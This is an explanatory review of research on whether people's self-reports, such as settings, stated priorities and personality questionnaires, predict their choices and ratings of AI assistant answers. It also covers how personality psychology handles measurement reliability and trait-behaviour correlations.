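# Whether people's self-descriptions predict what they actually want from an AI assistant

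## What people report about themselves, and what counts as wanting

The makers of AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude can learn what people want by asking them or by watching what they do. Asking produces self-descriptions, meaning anything people report about themselves or their wishes, from answers to a personality questionnaire to a ticked box on a settings page. Watching produces a record of which answers people choose, what scores they give and whether they come back. Psychologists, economists and designers of recommender systems (the software that suggests films or products) have long compared the two kinds of evidence. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 extend the comparison to assistants built on language models.

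A hypothetical user, Ruth, signs up for an assistant and ticks "concise" on a form about how she would like it to answer. Over the next few weeks, the assistant occasionally shows her two answers side by side and asks which she prefers. She usually picks the longer one. Several explanations fit her record equally well. She may not know what she wants. The longer answers may have contained the fact she needed. By "concise" she may have meant free of padding, while the form's designer meant a low word count. She may enjoy a long answer as she reads it but later wish she had spent less time on it. Or she may like long answers, but less than most users do, in which case her tick was true and useful even though it seems to contradict her choices.

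### Reports and outcomes

Ruth's tick is a setting. Software can act on it directly, but she can only choose from the options a designer wrote. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, point out that settings pages typically invite people to describe themselves by broad attributes such as accurate, safe, concise or creative. A written instruction lets her explain in her own words how the assistant should behave. A stated priority is a rating of how much some general quality of responses matters to her. The PRISM dataset, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues collected in late 2023 from 1,500 people in 75 countries, contains both written instructions and stated priorities. Participants wrote two to five sentences on how they wanted an AI to behave. They also rated from 0 to 100 how important it was that a model "produces factual and informative responses", and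 rated seven other qualities the same way.

Trait reports and opinions are less directly related to what a person wants from an assistant's answers. A trait report is a person's answers to a personality questionnaire, which researchers usually score on the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. An opinion is a view on something other than the assistant, such as religion or taxation. Trait reports and opinions need not mention AI, so anyone who predicts from them has to assume a link, such as that agreeable people like a warm tone, and the prediction's accuracy depends on that assumption.

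The outcomes that a self-description might predict are just as varied. Ruth may choose between two answers, rate an answer on a scale, keep using the assistant or drop it, or say in a survey that she is satisfied. She may also endorse or regret how she uses the assistant after thinking it over.

These outcomes can disagree even when one person produces them all in the same hour. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 of the PRISM participants returned after two years and talked with four models side by side, without knowing which was which. They rated and ranked the four conversations and gave the most they would pay for each model. The researchers also recorded which model each person wrote to first and how much they wrote to each one. The model a participant rated highest was also the one they would pay most for 72.3% of the time, and it was the one they ranked first only 68.8%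 of the time. Explicit judgements matched the two behavioural signals only about 30 to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. A self-description that predicts ratings well may therefore predict engagement badly, and a session of about an hour cannot show who would still be using a model a month later.

### Stated, revealed and reflective preferences

A stated preference is what a person says she prefers, through a priority, an instruction or a setting. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what she chooses or rates highly. In economics, *How are preferences revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) defines revealed preferences as the tastes that would explain a person's observed actions. Scores count as revealed even though a person has to report them, because she is reacting to a particular answer rather than describing her wishes in general. *Should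 I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compares stating and revealing preferences as ways to instruct an AI agent, either by writing a prompt or by making choices from which the agent infers what the person wants.

A reflective preference is what a person endorses on consideration, which may differ from what she chooses in the moment. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) defines a closely related idea, reflective endorsement, as how far a person, with the preferences she has at time T, still supports the whole course of events up to T. This depends on T, so Ruth might approve of her long answers on Friday and regret them at the end of the month. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) lists ideal preferences, roughly what a person would want if she were rational and informed, among the things an AI could serve. Ideal preferences are harder to study because a researcher can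 ask Ruth what she thinks a month later, but can't interview a fully informed version of her. Which of these should count is in dispute, though *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences alone are not enough.

People may sometimes have no preference to report. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched PRISM for people who had rated an identical exchange more than once. One person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers call this a non-attitude, an answer from someone who holds no view but responds because the task demands it. A constructed preference is one the person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. For example, one participant gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye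 is a good role model, which a reader could see as balanced or evasive. Among 44 cases where a person's ratings differed by at least 15 points, the researchers classed 57% as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences. They had selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the percentages don't show how common either is among ratings in general.

### How ratings reach the assistant

Other people's ratings have shaped an assistant before Ruth types a word. Ghafouri and colleagues describe the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in three stages. Annotators compare pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict those marks by assigning each response a score. Developers then adjust the language model so that its responses earn high scores. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives the usual link between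 scores and choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(A) − R(B))

R is the score of a response to the user's query, and σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. If annotators tend to favour longer answers, R rises with length, and the language model learns to write longer answers. A reward model of this kind is a pooled model, meaning that it is trained on everyone's choices together and has no information about the person choosing.

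To tailor responses to Ruth, developers can put text about her into the prompt, the input a language model processes before it answers. This text may include her settings, her written instruction or a summary of earlier conversations. Kirk and colleagues note that deployed systems typically personalise in this way. The alternative is to train on her own ratings. In the version they tested, each user has a short block of learned numbers, placed before her question, that takes up the space of ten tokens (the word fragments a model processes). Training adjusts both the block and the model to make responses like the ones she preferred more likely.

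A new user has no ratings to train on, so the system falls back on a generic block learned from everybody. Serving a user without any behavioural data is called the cold start problem. Self-descriptions can help most here, because Ruth's tick is all the system has on her first day.

### Measuring how well a report predicts

Psychologists usually express the link between a report and an outcome as a correlation, r, which runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. The number becomes easier to grasp as a bet on two people. If one of them scores higher on the report, how often does the same person also score higher on the outcome? For two normally distributed variables the chance is

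1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

so that r = 0.1 gives about 53%, r = 0.3 gives 60% and r = 0.5 gives 67%.

The formula follows from subtracting the second person's score from the first person's on each variable. The two differences are again normally distributed with correlation r. Once put on a common scale, they behave like the projections of a randomly pointing arrow onto two lines at an angle θ, where cos θ = r. The projections have opposite signs only when the arrow falls in one of two wedges that together fill a share θ/π of the circle, so the chance of agreement is 1 − arccos(r)/π, which equals the expression above.

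Li (2018), in *Probability-of-Superiority SEM (PS-SEM)*, credits this use of the formula to a 1994 paper by Dunlap, who required both variables to be continuous and normally distributed. Wuensch (2015), in *The Common Language Effect Size Statistic*, illustrates it with Karl Pearson's data on the heights of fathers and sons, where r was 0.40. If Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's. Scores that cluster at the top of a scale are not normally distributed, so for them the percentages are only a guide.

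An observed correlation also depends on how well researchers have measured each side. Reliability is how far a measurement repeats when the same person is measured again, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for perfect repetition. If the errors in the two measurements are independent,

observed r = true r × √(reliability of report × reliability of outcome)

Suppose the true correlation between liking brevity and choosing short answers is 0.5. The questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8, and the measure of behavior, based on only a few choices, has a reliability of 0.2. Measurement error multiplies the correlation by the square root of 0.8 × 0.2, which is 0.4, so the study will find a correlation of about 0.20. If you took two people and guessed that the one who reported liking brevity more would also choose short answers more often, you would be right about 56% of the time, instead of 67% without measurement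 error. A researcher studying whether people understand themselves can divide the observed correlation by 0.4 to recover the true 0.5. For a company predicting a user's next choice, 0.20 is the relevant figure because the company has to predict the choice with its noise included.

People don't always make the same choice when they compare the same two answers again. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They picked the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it allows a rough calculation. Suppose everyone leans towards one answer in each pair and chooses it with probability p on each occasion. Two choices then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)²,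 which is 0.68 when p = 0.8. Under that assumption, even perfect knowledge of everyone's leanings would correctly predict only 80% of single choices.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of choices that a predictor gets right. For each participant in PRISM, Chen and colleagues take every pair of responses that the participant rated differently and count how often the predictor puts the two in the right order. They then average over participants. Random guessing gives 50%, as it does in the bet on two people, but that bet is about which of two people scores higher, not which of two responses one person prefers.

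A pooled model can reach a pairwise accuracy well above 50% without using anything specific to Ruth, by favouring the answers that nearly everyone likes. Incremental gain measures how much accuracy personal information adds to a pooled model. In the same analysis of PRISM, a pooled model ordered 65.8% of pairs correctly. The most helpful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a more flexible pooled model, again with no personal information, raised it by 1.11. If the pooled model is weak, some of the gain attributed to personal data may come from things that are true of everybody.

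### What people want on average, and who wants it more

Evidence about whether people want short answers on average does not settle whether those who ask for short answers want them more than others do, or vice versa. If everyone overstated their preference for short answers by 30 points, the average report would be badly wrong, but the correlation between report and behaviour would not change.

In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), participants on average ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting help with a piece of writing, but urgency had almost no relation to their choices. The effort a task required had the strongest relation to their choices (a correlation of about 0.60), but its average rank was slightly lower, at 2.18 against 2.06 for urgency. As a group, participants misjudged what influenced their choices, though the two ranks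 are close. These averages don't show whether the people who ranked urgency first acted on it more than the others did.

Self-reports can also be right about a group but of little help in telling its members apart. PRISM participants rated the importance of helpfulness at 89.6 out of 100 on average and factuality at 88.7, with standard deviations (the typical distance from the average) of 14.3 and 16.2. Nearly everyone wants useful and true answers, so we learn little about a person from a high rating. Ratings of the importance of reflecting one's own values averaged 54.2 and varied more, with a standard deviation of 26.3, so they could be more useful for distinguishing between users.

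The same distinction applies to Ruth. People prefer longer answers on average, and in the opening round of *PRISM-X*, each additional 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds that a participant would choose a response. Ruth's tick might reveal her feature weight for length, which is how much the length of a response changes her rating of it. Chen and colleagues found that people who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight. Suppose that the extra length of one answer adds 5 points to an average user's rating and 2 points to Ruth's. Both users pick the longer answer if the two are otherwise equal, and the shorter one if the longer is 10 points worse in other respects. They choose differently only when the longer answer is 2 to 5 points worse in other respects. A pooled model that ignores Ruth's tick mispredicts her choice only in that narrow range, so even a truthful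 self-description may add very little to its accuracy.

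## How well personality questionnaires predict behaviour

Psychologists have compared trait reports with behaviour for about a century. They mostly studied acts such as talking, helping and being punctual, not choices between an assistant's answers. But predicting Ruth's choices from her personality involves the same obstacles. Personality usually correlates weakly with any single act and better with a person's average over many acts.

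### From answers to a trait score

Soto and John (2017), in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, divided each of the Big Five into three narrower traits, called facets. Openness, for example, consists of intellectual curiosity, aesthetic sensitivity and creative imagination. They drew their material from 885 adjectives and 2,552 short phrases that adults in Oregon had rated as descriptions of themselves. For each facet, they chose a few central adjectives and looked for other adjectives and phrases that correlated with those and with little else. "Act as a leader" correlated 0.36 with "assertive" and only 0.26 with "outgoing", so they used it for assertiveness. They tested 110 statements on 1,000 people online and kept 60, four for each facet.

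Suppose Ruth rates the four statements on intellectual curiosity from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). She gives 5 to "Is curious about many different things", 3 to "Is complex, a deep thinker", 2 to "Avoids intellectual, philosophical discussions" and 3 to "Has little interest in abstract ideas". Agreement with the last two indicates low curiosity, so the scorer subtracts those answers from 6, which turns the 2 into a 4 and leaves the 3 unchanged. Her average is 3.75, which is above the midpoint of 3 but half a standard deviation below the average of 1,000 visitors to a personality website (mean 4.10, standard deviation 0.70). Half the statements on every scale are reversed in this way, so someone who strongly agrees with everything scores 3.

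The resulting scores are fairly reliable. When 110 students took the questionnaire again after eight weeks, their two scores on each of the Big Five correlated 0.80 on average. By the previous section's formula for measurement error, a questionnaire with that reliability lowers a true correlation by only about a tenth. If trait reports predict behaviour badly, unreliable scores can't be the main reason.

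### The 0.30 ceiling

In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), the psychologist Walter Mischel argued that traits were of limited use in predicting behaviour because their correlations with it rarely exceeded about 0.30. Psychologists came to mock this figure as the "personality coefficient", according to *The Power of Personality* (Roberts, Kuncel and colleagues, 2007). If you bet that whichever of two people scores higher on a trait will also show more of the related behaviour, a correlation of 0.30 means you will be right 60% of the time.

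In *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, Mischel (2004) describes his attack on the assumption that a person who is more conscientious than others in one situation will also be so in most others. Theodore Newcomb had tested a similar idea about extraversion in the 1920s. He followed 51 boys through 21 situations at a summer camp and kept daily records of behaviour such as how much each boy talked at meals and how much he played alone. The average correlation between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in another was about 0.14, so a boy's talkativeness at meals did little to predict whether he would seek company afterwards.

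Some psychologists, known as situationists, concluded that circumstances matter more than personality. David Funder writes in *The Person-Situation Debate* that they also thought people were mistaken to see one another as consistent. Mischel himself later wrote that both sides of the debate had missed that behaviour depends on how a particular person responds to a particular situation.

### Averaging over occasions

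Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that researchers had often made an unequal comparison between a questionnaire score, which averages many answers, and a single act. In four studies, he averaged people's behaviour over more and more days. The averages became much more stable, and objective measures of behaviour began to correlate reliably with personality questionnaires.

To see why, treat behaviour on any occasion as the person's usual level plus a chance departure from it. Set the total variance at 1. The usual level then accounts for r, the reliability of one occasion, and chance accounts for 1 − r. If we average k occasions, the variance due to people's usual levels stays at r, but independent chance departures partly cancel and their variance falls to (1 − r)/k. The reliability of the average is r divided by the new total, r + (1 − r)/k. This simplifies to the Spearman-Brown formula:

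reliability of the average = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

In the earlier example about brevity, a few choices had a reliability of 0.2. If those choices count as one occasion, ten such occasions together have a reliability of 2/2.8, or about 0.71. If the true correlation is still 0.5 and the questionnaire's reliability is still 0.8, the observed correlation rises from 0.20 to 0.5 × √(0.8 × 0.71), or about 0.38.

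| Occasions averaged | Reliability of behaviour | Observed correlation | Correct guesses about two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 56% |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 61% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 62% |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 64% |

The correlation rises most over the first observations, and error in the questionnaire keeps it below 0.45 however long the researcher watches. If Newcomb's 21 situations were interchangeable samples of extraversion with an average correlation of 0.14, a boy's behaviour in one would be a poor guide to his behaviour in another, but his average over all of them would have a reliability of about 0.77.

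The formula also applies to questionnaire items, which is one reason to ask many of them. Each Big Five score in the full inventory averages the answers to 12 statements and has an internal consistency (reliability estimated from how well those answers agree) of about 0.87. Colby College's *The Big Five Inventory–2 (BFI-2)* also offers a 15-item form with three statements per trait. By the formula, using a quarter as many statements should lower each score's reliability to about 0.63. Soto and John recommend the full version for most studies.

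A trait may therefore predict a person's pattern over a year but be a poor predictor of their next choice. If a developer wants to know which of two users will more often prefer short answers over the coming year, the relevant correlation is near the bottom of the table. But if the developer wants to know which of two answers Ruth will pick this afternoon, no errors have averaged out, and the prediction is no better than before. The calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. Ten choices made in one sitting, on one topic and in one mood, average out less error than ten choices spread over a month.

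William Fleeson's work supports this view of traits as averages. In studies he published in 2001, people reported several times a day for two or three weeks how they had just been behaving. The typical person showed almost every level of every trait, quiet at one moment and talkative at another, but each person's average was nearly the same in both halves of the period. Fleeson proposed that a trait is a distribution of momentary behaviour, so an extravert is more outgoing on average but still often quiet. In 2009 he and Patrick Gallagher combined 15 such studies and found that questionnaire scores correlated between 0.42 and 0.56 with people's average behaviour, well above Mischel's ceiling. However, participants usually reported both their traits and their behaviour, and someone who thinks of herself as talkative may also remember talking more.

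### What averaging hides

Mischel accepted that averages distinguish people reliably but objected that they discard the stable ways a person's behaviour varies between situations. At a summer camp for children with behaviour problems, he and his colleagues recorded aggression separately for different situations, such as being teased by other children or warned by an adult. Children who were equally aggressive overall were aggressive in different situations, and these differences persisted. One child might lash out when others approached him to play but take an adult's scolding calmly, while another did the reverse. Mischel called these if-then patterns behavioural signatures.

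Ruth could have a signature too. She might want two lines when she asks for a spreadsheet formula and two pages when she asks about a medical symptom, while another user wants the opposite. Their average preferred length would be the same, and a questionnaire on general traits couldn't tell them apart. Seeing more of Ruth's choices would help the assistant only if it kept track of what she had been asking about.

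In an earlier study, Mischel and Philip Peake observed college students' conscientiousness in classrooms, dormitories and libraries over a semester. Students who saw themselves as consistent behaved consistently in similar situations, but their behaviour varied no less than other students' from one kind of situation to another. People may therefore describe themselves as consistent because they act the same way in similar situations. Ruth may likewise tick "concise" because she always wants short answers to the questions she asks most, without thinking about her other questions.

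### How much a correlation of 0.30 is worth

Averaging does not solve the original problem of predicting single acts. In 1983, Funder and Daniel Ozer asked whether correlations of 0.30 or 0.40 were low compared with the situationists' own evidence, and converted the results of classic experiments to correlations. People helped less when they were in a hurry (0.39) and when there were more bystanders (0.38). In Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which an experimenter told participants to give someone electric shocks, obedience correlated with the victim's isolation at 0.42 and with the experimenter's closeness at 0.36. These were famous experiments, and a later review cited in W. W. Norton's chapter found a lower average effect for situations, 0.21.

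This undermines the claim that situations are much more powerful than traits, but it doesn't make either a strong predictor. Funder also uses a method called the binomial effect size display to argue that a correlation of 0.40 means a correct prediction 70% of the time. That method splits the trait and the behaviour into two equal categories each, and takes 0.40 as the correlation between the categories. A better guide for questionnaire scores is 63%, which is how often a person above the middle on the trait is also above the middle on the behaviour if both are continuous and normally distributed. This figure comes from the same formula as the bet on two people.

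Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, suggest treating a correlation of 0.10 as small, 0.20 as medium and 0.30 as large. They argue in part that small effects add up, citing Robert Abelson's calculation that a baseball player's batting skill correlates only about 0.06 with success in a single turn at bat but matters a great deal over a season of several hundred turns. Small effects could also add up for an assistant that Ruth uses every day, but her experience improves only if adding her trait report predicts what she wants better than a model pooled across all users does alone.

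Roberts and colleagues studied major life outcomes rather than laboratory behaviour. They gathered studies that had measured people and then followed them for years, and converted the results to correlations. They then compared how well traits, socioeconomic status (income, education and occupation) and IQ predicted those outcomes. The table gives the strength of each average correlation, but not its sign.

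| Predictor | Death during the study | Divorce |
|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| IQ | 0.06 | too few studies |
| Conscientiousness | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Extraversion | 0.07 | not calculated |
| Neuroticism | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Agreeableness (for death, hostility) | 0.04 | 0.18 |

Conscientious people lived longer, and neurotic people divorced more. Traits predicted these outcomes at least as well as factors widely considered important, but every figure in the table is well below 0.30. The comparison shows that traits matter across a population, where a slightly lower risk of death affects many people, but it would be a poor basis for telling one couple that they will divorce.

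In 2019 Christopher Soto published an attempt to replicate 78 links between the Big Five personality traits and life outcomes. About 87% of the attempts found a statistically significant link in the expected direction, and the new effects were typically 77% as strong as the originals. Soto relied on online surveys in which people reported their traits and outcomes at one time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Replicability Project Bolsters Research Correlating Personality Traits and Life Outcomes*. The replication effects tended to be larger where the original study had measured the outcome by self-report. The project is therefore better evidence that self-descriptions agree with other self-descriptions than that they predict what people will do.

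Using the same data, Soto (2021) found that most of the links held across gender, age and ethnicity, but many weakened substantially when he controlled for the overlap between traits. For instance, agreeable people are often also conscientious, so an outcome that seems to result from one trait may be due as much to the other.

### Matching the report to the behaviour

Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein explained in 1977 why some self-reports predict behaviour much better than others. They were writing about attitudes, but their reasoning extends to other self-descriptions. Every behaviour involves an action, a target, a context and a time. Under their compatibility principle, a report predicts a behaviour best when both are defined at the same level of generality on these four elements.

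In 1979, Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard tested whether attitudes predict behaviour better when the questions match the behaviour more closely. They asked women about their attitudes and recorded whether they used the contraceptive pill over the next two years. Attitudes to birth control in general correlated 0.08 with use of the pill. The correlation was 0.32 for attitudes to the pill, 0.53 for attitudes to using it, and 0.57 for attitudes to using it during the next two years. Nearly all of the improvement came from specifying the pill and the act of using it. In a 1995 review of research on attitudes, Stephen Kraus identified eight studies that had varied how closely the attitude matched the behaviour while keeping other things the same. On average, closely matched attitudes correlated 0.54 with behaviour, and general ones 0.13.

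A Big Five score is much less specific than Ruth's choices. The item "Is efficient, gets things done" doesn't mention an assistant, an answer or an occasion. Her tick for "concise" at least refers to answers, but it doesn't specify what she is asking about or when. A report that she wants the shorter of two answers when she asks for a recipe on a weeknight would probably predict that choice well, but it would cover very few of her choices.

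Personality psychologists call the choice between broad and narrow scales the trade-off between bandwidth and fidelity. In Soto and John's research, the Big Five scores together explained an average of 27% of the variation in 20 outcomes, while the 15 narrower facets explained 33%. Adding predictors can increase the variation explained by chance, but ten facet scores that researchers had derived from the older version of the questionnaire explained only 27%. Soto and John concluded that designing the narrow scales well helped more than adding scales. All 20 outcomes were reported by the participants or people who knew them, so the scores probably explain less of the variation in behaviour that a machine records.

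The compatibility principle also explains why Epstein's averages worked. A general report about a person is too broad to match a single act, but it roughly matches a total over many acts. In 1974, Fishbein and Ajzen found that general attitudes to religion predicted few of 100 religious behaviours, such as praying before meals, but predicted their total well.

### Questionnaires and laboratory tasks

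Questionnaires correlate weakly with laboratory tasks meant to measure the same trait, even though the tasks let a researcher record behaviour directly under the same conditions for everyone. In a 2011 review of research on self-control, Angela Duckworth and Margaret Kern found that different questionnaires correlated about 0.50 with one another but only about 0.10 with tasks that test people's ability to hold back a response.

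In *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, published in 2020, Junhua Dang, Kevin King and Michael Inzlicht blamed the low reliability of many tasks for part of the gap. The Stroop task is a good example. Participants name the colour of the ink in which a word appears, and they take longer when the word "red" appears in blue. The score is the difference between a person's average time on mismatched words and on matched ones. Subtraction removes whatever the two averages have in common, including the person's general speed, but the random errors in both remain. If the two averages are equally variable, each with reliability a and a correlation of c between them, then

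reliability of the difference = (a − c) / (1 − c)

If two averages each have a reliability of a = 0.9 and correlate at c = 0.8, the difference between them has a reliability of only 0.5. Reliability is reduced further because researchers favour tasks that slow nearly everyone down by a similar amount. Such tasks work well as experiments but leave few stable differences between people to measure. In a 2018 study, Craig Hedge, Georgina Powell and Petroc Sumner had people repeat seven well-known tasks. The reliabilities ranged from 0 to 0.82, and most were low.

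Low reliability can't fully explain the weak correlations between questionnaires and tasks. If a questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 and a task 0.4, correcting an observed correlation of 0.10 for error in both raises it to only about 0.18. Dang and colleagues also propose that the two methods measure different things. A task measures what people can do for a few minutes when a researcher tells them to try hard, whereas people report on a questionnaire what they usually do when nobody is giving instructions.

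A weak correlation with a task is therefore poor evidence that a person has misdescribed herself. In 2019 Ian Eisenberg and colleagues gave 522 people many questionnaires and tasks related to self-control. The questionnaires modestly predicted outcomes such as smoking, drinking and mental health, while the tasks barely predicted them. Participants reported those outcomes themselves, which favours the questionnaires. Still, choosing between a few pairs of answers in a test session is also a short task, and Ruth's choices could be a worse guide to what she usually wants than her own description.

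### Acquaintances and digital traces

If people describe themselves inaccurately, others might describe them better. Soto and John compared students' self-ratings with ratings by people who knew them, for 184 pairs. Agreement was highest for extraversion, at 0.69, and lowest for openness, at 0.42. Agreement doesn't show which rating is right, so Simine Vazire tested both kinds against behaviour in *Who Knows What About a Person?* (2010). Her 165 participants rated themselves, and friends and strangers rated them. The participants then took tests, including a group discussion and an intelligence test, designed to reveal several traits.

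Participants were the best judges of their own neuroticism, which others cannot easily see. Friends were better judges of intelligence and creativity, where people have reasons to flatter themselves. For traits related to extraversion, such as talkativeness, everyone did about equally well. By Vazire's reasoning, Ruth should know better than her friends whether long answers make her anxious, but they may be better judges of how much technical detail she can follow.

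In 2010, Brian Connelly and Deniz Ones combined 263 samples covering about 44,000 people. Ratings by others predicted academic achievement and job performance better than self-ratings did, and adding them to self-ratings improved the predictions. Some of the advantage for job performance may arise because it is often measured by a supervisor's rating, which is also an observer's impression. Ratings by others also benefit from averaging, because a researcher can combine ratings from several acquaintances but has only one self-rating.

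Digital traces are a third source, and using them doesn't require anyone's judgement. In a 2015 paper, *Computer-Based Personality Judgments Are More Accurate Than Those Made by Humans*, Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell trained a statistical model to predict volunteers' scores on a 100-item questionnaire from their Facebook Likes, then tested it on volunteers it had not been trained on. Its predictions correlated 0.56 with people's own scores, compared with 0.49 for a Facebook friend's ratings. The model matched a work colleague's accuracy with about 10 Likes and a spouse's with about 300.

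In this comparison, accuracy meant agreement with a self-report, so the result can't show that a computer describes people better than they describe themselves. The friends also answered only ten questions, which lowers the reliability of their ratings. The model did predict some other outcomes better than self-ratings did, but this could be partly because a score calculated from Likes can include information about age or politics that isn't part of the trait.

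Later estimates are lower. In a 2018 meta-analysis of personality predictions from social media, Danny Azucar, Davide Marengo and Michele Settanni found average correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion. In 2020, Clemens Stachl and colleagues tried to predict 624 volunteers' questionnaire scores from 30 days of phone logs covering calls, app use, music and movement. The typical correlation was 0.37 for the traits they could predict, and they could not predict agreeableness. A developer who used phone logs to estimate a trait, and then used the trait to predict a preferred style of answer, would lose accuracy at both steps. Once Ruth has left enough data to estimate her personality, it will often be simpler to predict her choices directly from that data.

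## Whether users' traits predict which assistant personality they prefer

A few lines in a prompt can make the same language model chatty and excitable or brief and reserved. If introverts like one style and extraverts the other, a developer could give new users a short questionnaire and choose an assistant to suit each of them. Researchers have tested this by measuring people's traits, varying the assistant's personality and asking people what they thought of it. Some personalities seem to please almost everyone, and matching the assistant to the person usually adds little.

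### Similarity and complementarity

The similarity hypothesis is that people prefer an assistant whose personality resembles their own. It comes from research on human attraction, which found that people tend to like others who share their attitudes and traits. The complementarity hypothesis is that people prefer an assistant that has traits they lack. *The Artificial Personality Model* (Dregger, Petz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone low in conscientiousness who prefers a highly conscientious machine.

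Introverts would prefer a reserved assistant if the similarity hypothesis is right, and an outgoing one if the complementarity hypothesis is right. In either case, users' reports of their traits would help predict which assistant they prefer. The reports wouldn't help if everyone liked the same assistant, or if tastes differed for reasons unrelated to the Big Five traits.

Early studies gave mixed evidence on whether people prefer a computer with a personality like their own. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues showed that people apply social rules such as politeness to computers, even while denying that they think of a computer as a person. In 1996 Youngme Moon and Nass had computers display messages in dominant or submissive language, and people felt more attracted to a computer that resembled them. In 2001 Nass and Kwan Min Lee found that extraverts preferred an extraverted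 computer voice, though Rahman and Desai note in *Vibe Check* (2025) that the effect was weaker in text. But in 2000 Katherine Isbister and Nass found that people tended to favour an interface character whose personality complemented their own.

Later experiments with scripted chatbots had mixed results. Some found that people engaged more with a customer service agent whose level of extraversion matched their own. One tested matching on three traits separately and found a clear benefit only for extraversion. Another, which used a health assistant, found no benefit from matching. Sarah Völkel and Lale Kaya found that agreeable people especially liked an agreeable chatbot, but that most people disliked a disagreeable one regardless of their own personality. Language models have since let researchers keep a chatbot's personality consistent through an open conversation and vary all five traits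 at once.

### Matching extraversion and matching opinion

The largest test of liking, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch's *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2026), compared the effects of sharing a personality trait and sharing an opinion in a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK. The researchers measured each person's extraversion with Soto and John's questionnaire and asked for their views on one of five topics, such as whether the rich should pay more tax or whether space exploration is worth the money. Participants then discussed the topic for three to five minutes with GPT-5, which the researchers had randomly instructed to behave as an extravert or an introvert and to argue for or against the proposition. Afterwards, participants rated the model's competence, trustworthiness, warmth and persuasiveness, and their own satisfaction.

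The table shows how far ratings rose, in standard deviations, for each one-standard-deviation improvement in match when the researchers analysed both kinds of match together.

| Rating | Matching opinion | Matching extraversion |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 0.19 | −0.06 |
| Trust | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Satisfaction | 0.16 | −0.05 |

People thought better of a model that agreed with them. They did not think better of a model that shared their level of extraversion, and may have thought slightly worse of it, although the 95% confidence interval for competence ran from −0.12 to just above zero.

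The negative figures come from the introverted model, which introverts rated lower than extraverts did on competence, trust, warmth and satisfaction. People at every level of extraversion rated the extraverted model about equally, so extraverts weren't simply more generous raters. Eder and colleagues suggest that a conversation stalls when an introvert talks to a hesitant partner, whereas an extravert is happy to fill the gaps. This is a form of complementarity, but it appeared with only one of the two models. The researchers also suggest that people have come to regard outgoing assistants as normal.

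Introverts may also have failed to recognise themselves in the introverted model. They rated it as less like themselves in thought and behaviour than extraverts did. When the researchers checked their prompts by giving the model the same questionnaire, it averaged 1.13 out of 5 for extraversion when told to be an introvert, and scored exactly 5 every time when told to be an extravert. Few people are so extreme. An introvert who is quiet at parties but talks happily about space exploration might find little in common with a model that hesitates over every reply. The experiment is therefore good evidence against matching people to this introverted model, but weaker evidence about an assistant that introverts would recognise as similar.

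The comparison between opinion and personality was also uneven. The researchers measured opinions with four questions on the topic the participant was about to discuss, while extraversion is a general tendency. By the compatibility principle, the opinion should predict reactions to that conversation better. But a user's views on tax would be of no use to an assistant helping her cook dinner.

Where opinions are relevant, though, they may be more informative than traits, because neither side of the argument was much more popular overall. Average satisfaction was 3.43 out of 5 with the model that argued for the proposition and 3.54 with the one that argued against it, so a developer who knew nothing about the user would have little reason to choose one over the other. These ratings don't show whether agreement helps people. Participants found the model that agreed with them more persuasive,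 but changed their minds more after talking to one that disagreed.

### A mirror and its opposite

Three experiments at Oxford seem to support the idea that people prefer assistants similar to themselves. Castiello, Pitliya and colleagues had each participant talk to two versions of a model and then rate both (*Affiliation in human-AI interactions is based on shared psychological traits*, 2026). In the first experiment, one version of GPT-4 acted anxious and the other did not. In the second, one version was extraverted and the other introverted. The researchers recruited 100 people for each experiment and, after exclusions, analysed data from 89 in the first and 97 in the second.

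Anxious people liked the anxious version more than other people did, and extraverts liked the extraverted version more than introverts did. Participants' scores on each of these traits correlated at about 0.2 with how much more they liked the version that had that trait. But calm people liked the calm version no more than other people did, and the same was true of introverts and the introverted version. The researchers suggest that calm and introversion are hard to convey in a short written conversation.

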